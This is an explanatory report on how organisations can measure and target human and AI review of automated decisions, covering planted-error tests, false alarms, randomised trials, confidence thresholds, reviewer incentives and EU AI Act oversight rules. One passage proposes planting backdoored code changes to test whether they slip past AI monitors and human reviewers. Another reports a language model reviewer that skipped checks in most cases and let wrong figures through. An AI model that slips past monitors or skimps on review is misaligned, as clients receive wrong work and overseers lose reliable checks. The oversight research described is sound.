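Good planted errors are hard to make. The first ones in the psychology benchmark were so basic that the AI systems caught them straight away. Making errors that were harder to catch required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

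Planted errors also tend to be easier to catch than real ones. On the same 42 designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real faults but 9 of 504 planted ones. Ghanem (2026) proposes, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, dividing the miss rate on a system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. A result of 1 would mean the planted errors were a fair test. For Mahmud's models, the result is about 3.

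Some industries already run such tests on people. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that the American airport security agency projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. They propose something similar for AI companies, some of which now use AI agents to write most of their code. An assessor would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. By their account, nobody has yet published a test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

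Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they suspect a test. A batch full of planted errors also makes errors seem common, which raises catch rates, as the mammogram study showed. Planting one error per 200 outputs would largely avoid both problems, but a test with 100 planted errors would then need 20,000 outputs. Someone also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors take effect.

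### Why false alarms need the larger sample

An organisation can't use planted errors to tell whether a reviewer flags too much. Eleven of Mahmud's 12 models were nearly the same by that measure, each missing at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

| Per 1,000 designs, if 50 were faulty | Faulty designs flagged | Correct designs flagged |
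|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 559 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48 | 17 |

GPT-4.1 is worse than Claude Haiku 5.5 at telling faulty designs from correct ones (its d' is about 1.9, compared with 3.9), even though its catch rate is slightly higher. It also rejects correct designs far too often. It rejected 59% of them, while a reviewer with the same d' and a neutral criterion would reject about 17%.

To estimate f, an organisation needs cases that it knows the system got right, and it needs many of them because right outputs are so common. When e is 5%, the change in accuracy is 0.05·h − 0.95·f, so one extra point of f cancels 19 extra points of h. For our usual reviewer, testing with 100 planted errors leaves an uncertainty of about 2.4 right decisions per 1,000, while testing with 100 known-correct cases leaves an uncertainty of about 21 per 1,000. If both kinds of test case cost the same, the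 best mix at these rates is eight or nine correct cases for every planted error.

Even with that mix, 1,000 test cases give a standard error of about 7 right decisions per 1,000. The 200 re-examined overrides give a smaller one, about 5, because the review changed the decision in every one of them. Test cases are still useful before a reviewer starts work, and when nobody can establish the right answer afterwards.

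An organisation that knows both rates can also tell whether a reviewer's judgment or readiness to object has changed. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking false alarms on work known to be good. Asking reviewers how sure they are may not be enough. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model that rejected the most correct recommendations reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected one, and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

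People's criterion can also shift by itself. Benk and Miller found that participants who received AI recommendations, with or without explanations, required less evidence of a theme in the test phase than in training, while those without AI help did not. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d' but did not differ in criterion, so hiring experts may not prevent the shift. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a measure closer to reviewing. It compares how often people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

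### When nobody learns the right answer

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the lender can see whether the applicant repays, but it has no such check when a reviewer overturns an approval.

Random assignment avoids much of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues worked out the method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) for human decisions with and without AI advice. The same reasoning works for decisions with and without review. Suppose a lender's software decides 2,000 applications, and a person reviews a randomly chosen half.

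| Per 1,000 applications | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 70 | 55 |
| Loans that borrowers repay | 630 | 635 |
| Refusals | 300 | 310 |

The reviews prevented 15 bad loans. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would repay. Five more of these people got loans in the reviewed group, so five fewer must have been wrongly refused. In total, the reviews prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000, even though nobody knows how many of the refused applicants in either group would have repaid.

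The method requires that a review affect repayment only through the decision, so applicants must not behave differently because they know a person looked. It also takes a lot of cases. With 1,000 applications per group, the standard error is about 27 mistakes, so a difference of 20 could easily be chance. The lender would need about 15,000 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 per 1,000.

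Randomising case by case also can't show whether the system's makers have become less careful, because that would affect both reviewed and unreviewed cases. To detect this, an organisation would have to introduce reviews for only some teams or periods. A reviewer's experience with one case may affect their decision on the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers how to design trials in which the same people decide many times.

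### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge made every decision, but saw the recommendation only in cases chosen at random.

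This design gives an exact estimate of how the judge's error rate changed with the recommendations. It can only give a range for the algorithm alone, because the algorithm never decided a case. The outcome is known when the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have demanded bail, but not when the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have released the person. Counting all these unknown cases in the algorithm's favour gives one end of the range, and counting them all against it gives the other. If they made up 5% of the total, the range would be 10 points wide. In Dane County, the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, so researchers could see the outcome in most disagreements.

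Across 1,891 first arrests, the algorithm's recommendations made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the algorithm alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. The judge's own decisions were clearly preferable if a needless demand for bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

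These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. Differences between the studies may explain why the results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm. The earlier study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, while in Dane County the algorithm's harsher cutoff counted against it. The courts and algorithms were also different.

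The Dane County design gives only a range for the comparison that matters most to an organisation that wants to know what its reviewers add. If the law allows some outputs to take effect without review, the organisation can get a single estimate by randomising which outputs are reviewed.

### Why appeals mislead

Cases re-examined on appeal are an unrepresentative sample of decisions, because the people affected choose which ones to challenge. Someone whose claim an insurer wrongly paid, for example, has no reason to appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that people may fail to object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends testing how accessible the process is instead of relying on the number of objections.

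The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show what share of denials are wrong, because it also depends on who appeals. Suppose 10% of an insurer's denials are wrong, and 20% of wrongly denied patients appeal but only 2% of the others do. Out of 1,000 denials there are 38 appeals, and 20 of them (53%) should succeed. At a second insurer, half of all denials are wrong and 5% of patients appeal whether or not the denial was right, so 50% of appeals should succeed. If appeals are decided correctly, the two insurers have similar success rates, although the second is wrong five times as often.

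Successful appeals give an organisation real errors to study for patterns. It can also remove the outcomes and use these cases as planted errors, which are more realistic than invented ones.

### Indicators of competent review

Ghanem proposes indicators that an organisation could monitor routinely, including the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, the typical review time compared with the time available, and the override rate compared with the system's measured error rate. Ghanem reports no new experiment, so the set as a whole is untested, but there is some evidence on individual indicators.

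The catch rate on planted faults has the most evidence supporting it, including the mammogram study and Mahmud's comparison with real faults. It varies with how well reviewers perform, but it probably overstates their performance.

Evidence is mixed on whether time and effort show that a review adds value. In *Counting the Bandages*, the researchers told a language model that drafts were wrong 3% of the time when the true figure was 30%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the model knew the true rate, it always looked something up and no wrong figures reached the client. A record of lookups would have exposed the problem. But the recruiters who spent longer on each application did not make significantly more correct decisions, so adequate time does not prove that a review was good.

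The comparison between override rate and error rate is based only on arithmetic. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing. That person corrects nothing, but a low override rate can be right. With the best cutoff for the 5% system, our usual reviewer would override only about 2% of its outputs.

These indicators don't include a false-alarm rate, and neither do the measures that Pistillo and colleagues propose for human reviewers. With the usual cutoff, our reviewer would catch 60% of planted errors and override 7.75% of outputs from a system that is wrong 5% of the time. Those figures might well reassure a manager, but this reviewer makes the system's results less accurate.

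## Which decisions should be reviewed when reviewer time is limited?

When our usual reviewer can override a system that is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%. The same reviewer raises accuracy if they instead pass the cases they flag to someone who examines them properly.

Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer flags 30 wrong ones and 47.5 right ones. Suppose an examiner spends five minutes on each of these 77.5 cases, catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right outputs. If the examiner's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, the examiner corrects 27 wrong outputs and wrongly changes about 2.4 right ones, so accuracy rises to about 97.5%.

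The examiner could not do this without the reviewer. Given all 1,000 outputs, the examiner would correct 45 errors and introduce 47.5, lowering accuracy from 95% to 94.75%. The examiner's break-even error rate is 5.3%, slightly above the system's error rate of 5%. But 39% of the flagged outputs are wrong, so examining them corrects far more errors than it introduces.

The second looks take about six and a half hours, and the quick reviews take 83 minutes at five seconds each. At $25 an hour, together they cost about $196 and add about 25 correct decisions, so the process saves money if a mistake costs more than about $8.

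A reviewer who escalates should also object more readily than one who overrides, because a false alarm usually wastes five minutes instead of overturning a right decision. If each mistake costs $100, an examination is worthwhile for any output with more than about a 7.5% chance of being wrong. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, our reviewer should then flag about 15% of outputs, and the gain rises to about 29 right decisions per 1,000. If each flag were an override, the reviewer should flag only about 2%.

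The gain shrinks if the examiner tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewer. An unusual but correct claim, for example, may look wrong to both if they read the same file. If the examiner repeats half of the reviewer's false alarms and still fixes 27 errors, about 24 correct outputs are overturned and accuracy is only 95.3%. If the examiner agrees with every flag, accuracy falls back to 93.25%. The examiner therefore needs evidence the reviewer lacked, such as the medical record or a phone call to the clinic. Even then, the examiner never sees the 20 wrong outputs that the reviewer passed.

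### Inspect everything or nothing

In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a rule for inspecting incoming parts. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective part through. Under the rule, it inspects every part if the share of defective parts is higher than this ratio, and none if the share is lower.

In our symbols, the rule is to review every case when the error rate e is above c/L, the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. This is the break-even rule for a perfect reviewer, with h and r equal to 1 and f equal to 0. If a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $100, the break-even error rate is 2%. At an error rate of 5%, each check gains $3 on average, so checking only half the cases would lose half the possible gain. At 1%, each check loses $1 on average, so it is better to check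 none.

The rule holds when every case is equally likely to be wrong, has the same stakes and costs the same to inspect, and when the error rate is stable or at least stays on one side of the break-even rate. Under these conditions, checking one case reveals nothing useful about the next, so checking only some of the cases is never best.

Automated decisions rarely meet these conditions. A system may be nearly certain about one claim and close to guessing on another, and one payment may be 500 times as large as the next. We can still apply Deming's rule separately to each group of similar cases, reviewing all of some groups and none of others. Limited staff time is a further complication, because an organisation may not be able to review every case that deserves it. (It may also do better with longer looks at fewer cases, as we saw earlier.)

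### Letting the system's confidence choose

Many systems produce a probability along with each answer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses this probability to divide cases into three groups. The system answers "no" when the probability is below a lower threshold and "yes" when it is above an upper one, and a person decides the cases in between.

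Their procedure for choosing the thresholds has four steps:

1. Collect the system's probabilities for a batch of cases.
2. Try many pairs of thresholds. For each pair, count the cases that would go to people and use the probabilities to estimate how well the whole arrangement would perform.
3. Discard every pair that requires more reviews than the staff can do.
4. Choose the best remaining pair.

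Repeating this for different amounts of staff time shows how much each extra review adds. If the aim is accuracy, the cases closest to 50% should go to people first, because a perfect reviewer's expected gain on each case is simply the chance that the automated answer is wrong. (The paper's main formula counts only correct "yes" decisions, which an organisation could maximise by accepting everything without review. A footnote offers the total number of right decisions instead, and we use that here.)

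Muric and Minton tested the procedure on simulated batches of 10,000 cases. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. When the simulated system was usually confident and answered "yes" and "no" equally often, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews added less and less.

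They also applied it to their company's software, which decides whether two database records match. F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs sent to people for review. But they didn't have the correct answers for these pairs and calculated F1 by assuming the software's probabilities were accurate, so the result shows only that the procedure runs on real data.

The procedure also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and Muric and Minton leave imperfect reviewers to future work. Our break-even rule shows what changes when reviewers do make mistakes. The table divides the usual 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, into four invented groups by how confident the system is in its answer.

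| Confidence | Outputs | Wrong before review | Net gain with a perfect reviewer | Net gain with our reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 7 | +7 | −30 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | +10 | −3.5 |
| 75% | 60 | 15 | +15 | +7 |
| 55% | 40 | 18 | +18 | +10 |

If the reviewer sees only the 100 least certain outputs, accuracy rises to 96.6%, in a tenth of the time that full review takes. Our reviewer does harm wherever the system's confidence is above 92.3%, so extra staff would make the results worse once they had finished the uncertain cases. Extra staff would always improve accuracy if the reviewers were perfect, because a perfect reviewer improves it in every row. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from their fact-checking experiment that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

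The table assumes that the reviewer is equally good in every row, but cases that are hard for the system may well be hard for people too. If our reviewer caught only 30% of the errors among the 100 uncertain outputs, the gain would fall from about 16 right decisions to between six and seven.

Confidence scores can also replace the quick review as a screen. Sending the 100 least certain outputs straight to the examiner produces about 26 more correct decisions in 8.3 hours. The quick reviews and second looks together produced about 25 more in 7.8 hours. An organisation with good confidence scores may therefore have little use for a quick look at every case.

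When stakes vary, the system's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions to review. Suppose a $50,000 payment has a 2% chance of going to the wrong account, a $100 payment has a 40% chance, and wrongly blocking either costs $20. With our reviewer, checking the large payment is worth about $599 and checking the small one about $23. An organisation with limited time should calculate the net value of reviewing each case, divide it by the time the review takes, and start with the cases that score highest.

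### Errors the system is sure about

In the table, 17 of the 50 errors are among the 900 outputs with a confidence of 95% or more, and review by confidence misses all 17. An organisation could have the reviewer screen those 900 outputs quickly and send any flagged ones to the examiner, but this would take nearly six hours and produce only about seven more correct decisions. That is a gain of 1.2 an hour, compared with 3.2 when the examiner works through the uncertain cases.

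The danger is greater when the confidence scores are wrong. Suppose clinics start to use a new billing code, which appears on 30 of the 900 confident outputs each day. The system assigns 99% confidence to these claims but gets 24 of the 30 wrong. Adjusting the thresholds would not reveal the problem as long as the system keeps assigning these claims high confidence.

Reviewing a small random sample of the confident outputs can expose a fault that affects many decisions. If the examiner checks 20 a day, which takes 100 minutes, about five errors with the new code will turn up in two working weeks. These checks directly fix very few decisions, but someone may notice that the errors have a code in common, and correcting the system would then prevent 24 errors a day.

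This is consistent with Deming's rule, which assumes that the organisation already knows its error rate. Deming advised firms that had stopped routine inspection to keep inspecting some incoming parts to gather information.

The random sample also shows whether confidence scores are accurate. If 5% of the sampled outputs with "99% confidence" are wrong, the thresholds are set incorrectly. Reviewing only the cases sent to people because of low confidence can't reveal this, since those cases don't include high-confidence outputs.

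### Asking people about part of a case

An organisation can also save reviewers' time within each case by having an AI assess every aspect of it and people assess only a few, an approach called human dispatching. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Researchers divided the review of a paper into ten aspects, including strength of evidence, originality and clarity of writing. Inexpensive language models rated all ten. A statistical model then combined these ratings with human ratings of selected aspects to predict the average score the paper's reviewers had given.

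The best aspects to ask people about are those where their judgments vary in ways the AI's ratings cannot predict, and where that variation affects the final score. A large gap between the AI's ratings and people's is not enough. If an AI rates every paper's originality two points too high but ranks the papers in the same order as people do, the statistical model can subtract the two points without human review.

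| Information used (AI ratings from GPT-5-mini) | Average error on a 1–10 scale |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
| AI ratings of all ten aspects | 0.70 |
| Human ratings of all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| AI ratings of all ten, human ratings of three | 0.475 |

With two other language models, using three human ratings gave results within 0.004 and 0.013 points of using all ten. The rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper. With two or three aspects, choosing at random produced errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than the rule did. Choosing the aspects where the AI and people seemed likely to disagree most also did much worse.

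Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the human ratings from existing reviews, so nobody reviewed only three aspects of a paper for this study. The reviewers had presumably considered the whole paper, and they had also set the scores that the model was used to predict. When the researchers instead used one reviewer's ratings to predict the other reviewers' scores, ratings of two aspects still gave 86–94% of the improvement available from all ten.

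They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the same paper to rate three aspects as to rate ten. Rating fewer aspects may save more time when each aspect has its own document. A clerk could answer one question about a claim, such as whether the doctor's letter gives a reason for the test, without opening the rest of the file.

Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random sample of cases, because AI errors on aspects that people don't assess would otherwise go unchecked. They also recommend that people always assess certain aspects. Their rule for selecting aspects never chose ethics, because at most 3.8% of the reviews mentioned it and the ratings hardly varied. Adding ethics as a compulsory fourth question barely changed the predictions.

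### What it costs to keep reviewers looking

All these schemes assume that reviewers make an effort on the cases they receive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the difficulty of ensuring this the *human–AI contracting paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and an employer who can't observe this effort pays according to whether the final decisions are right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) includes this model as a special case.

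Suppose a careful look costs the reviewer 10 cents' worth of effort and catches 60% of errors, while a careless one catches none. If the employer pays a bonus for each right decision, the careful look earns that bonus in an extra e × 0.6 of cases. The bonus has to be at least:

$0.10 / (0.6 × e)

This is $3.33 when the system is wrong 5% of the time and $16.67 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer also has to pay it on almost every case, since almost every output is right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the pay required to sustain a given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

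The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. An employer who could impose a large enough penalty for each missed error would not face the same rising cost. Reviewers may also care about doing the job well, which the model leaves out.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three responses that could be rational for a firm: adopting less AI, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also says that oversight costs less when people can tell which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. In our example, one third of the 100 least certain outputs are wrong, so the bonus needed for a careful look at them is about 51 cents instead of $3.33.

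Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors. If an employer plants errors in 2% of cases and pays $8.33 for each one caught, a careful look is again worth 10 cents to the reviewer. The employer pays an average of 10 cents per case in bonuses, however accurate the system becomes.

Yin and colleagues' model assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct output. In practice, when there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who reversed every output would collect every bonus. To prevent this, the employer would have to include outputs known to be correct and deduct money when reviewers overturn them. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real data with simulated reviewers, so we don't know how people would respond to it.

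### Accountability, hearings and rare disasters

Organisations also review decisions for reasons other than accuracy. Some of these reasons fit into our formulas, and others are reasons to value the review itself.

A named reviewer gives regulators and customers someone to hold responsible. If responsibility makes the reviewer more careful, that benefit is already included in a higher h or a lower f. If people value having a responsible person even when no decision changes, we can add a fixed benefit, v, to the net value of each review. When every mistake costs $100, letting our usual reviewer override the 5% system loses about $1.79 per case, so v would have to exceed that. Letting the reviewer escalate would provide the same named person without the loss. But a person with only a few seconds and no power to change the system is a poor choice to answer for its errors.

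A hearing gives the person affected a chance to explain their case. It can supply facts that neither the system nor the reviewer has, such as why a doctor ordered a test, and this raises h. Many people would also consider a hearing fair whether or not it changed the result, which h doesn't measure. A quick review can't replace a hearing, because a reviewer who looks at a screen for five seconds doesn't hear from the person affected. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to obtain human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, express their view and contest the result. An organisation can use its limited reviewer time for those who ask, provided that asking is easy.

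The calculation accounts for rare disasters through L. Suppose one output in 100,000 would cause a loss of $10 million, an average of $100 per output. If a false alarm costs $20, our reviewer's false alarms and time cost about $1.03 per case, so a catch rate of just over 1% would justify the review. If the loss would bankrupt the organisation, it may reasonably spend more on review than this average suggests.

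But even when L is enormous, a review doesn't help if the reviewer cannot see the problem. Before relying on this argument, an organisation should describe the disaster it has in mind and test whether reviewers notice planted examples of it. A software limit that blocks every payment above $1 million until someone approves it may be cheaper and more reliable than a quick look at every payment.

Review can also keep people able to do the work if the system fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a model of this, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. People gain skill when they work on cases that the AI got wrong and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. The share of cases they must work on to keep their skill constant is:

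1 / (1 + k·e)

Here k is the skill gained from one AI error divided by the skill lost from one case left to the AI. If k is 20, people must work on half of all cases when e is 5%, and 83% when e is 1%. These shares depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct outputs. If a correct output teaches a tenth as much as a wrong one, the shares fall to 26% and 31%. The rates of learning and forgetting used here are invented. In any case, people gain skill by working through cases, so an organisation that wants to preserve their skill should have them decide some cases without the AI instead of glancing at all of them.

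### When the law requires a person who can overrule the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them disregard, override or reverse an output. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed it, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and the pricing of health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

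According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A separate rule applies to systems for public authorities.

Other countries have similar laws or are considering them. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, says that Vietnam's law bans obstructing the human mechanisms that control AI, and that a right to human review proposed in Malaysia would require reviewers with the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

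Article 14 does not generally require someone to look at every output, although for systems that identify people by their biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An organisation may therefore be able to concentrate its reviewers' time on uncertain and high-stakes cases, unless another law requires it to review every case.

When a reviewer's flags are too weak to justify an override, the most accurate policy is to ignore them, but a bank subject to Article 14 can't forbid its staff to overrule its credit system. It can show reviewers how often the system is right at each level of confidence, and ask those who disagree with a confident output to look for further evidence first. If it also requires a manager's approval, and managers almost never give it, reviewers can rarely override the system in practice. Courts have not yet had to decide how far an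 organisation may restrict overrides, because the duties do not apply yet.

Letting reviewers override a system need not make decisions worse if they do it sparingly. The World Economic Forum article cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, or roughly 570 good overrides and 70 bad ones. Radiologists are specialists who can read the scan themselves, so a clerk with a few seconds per case should not expect the same success. But even our usual reviewer would slightly improve the 5% system with the stricter cutoff described earlier, because about 70% of their overrides would then be right.
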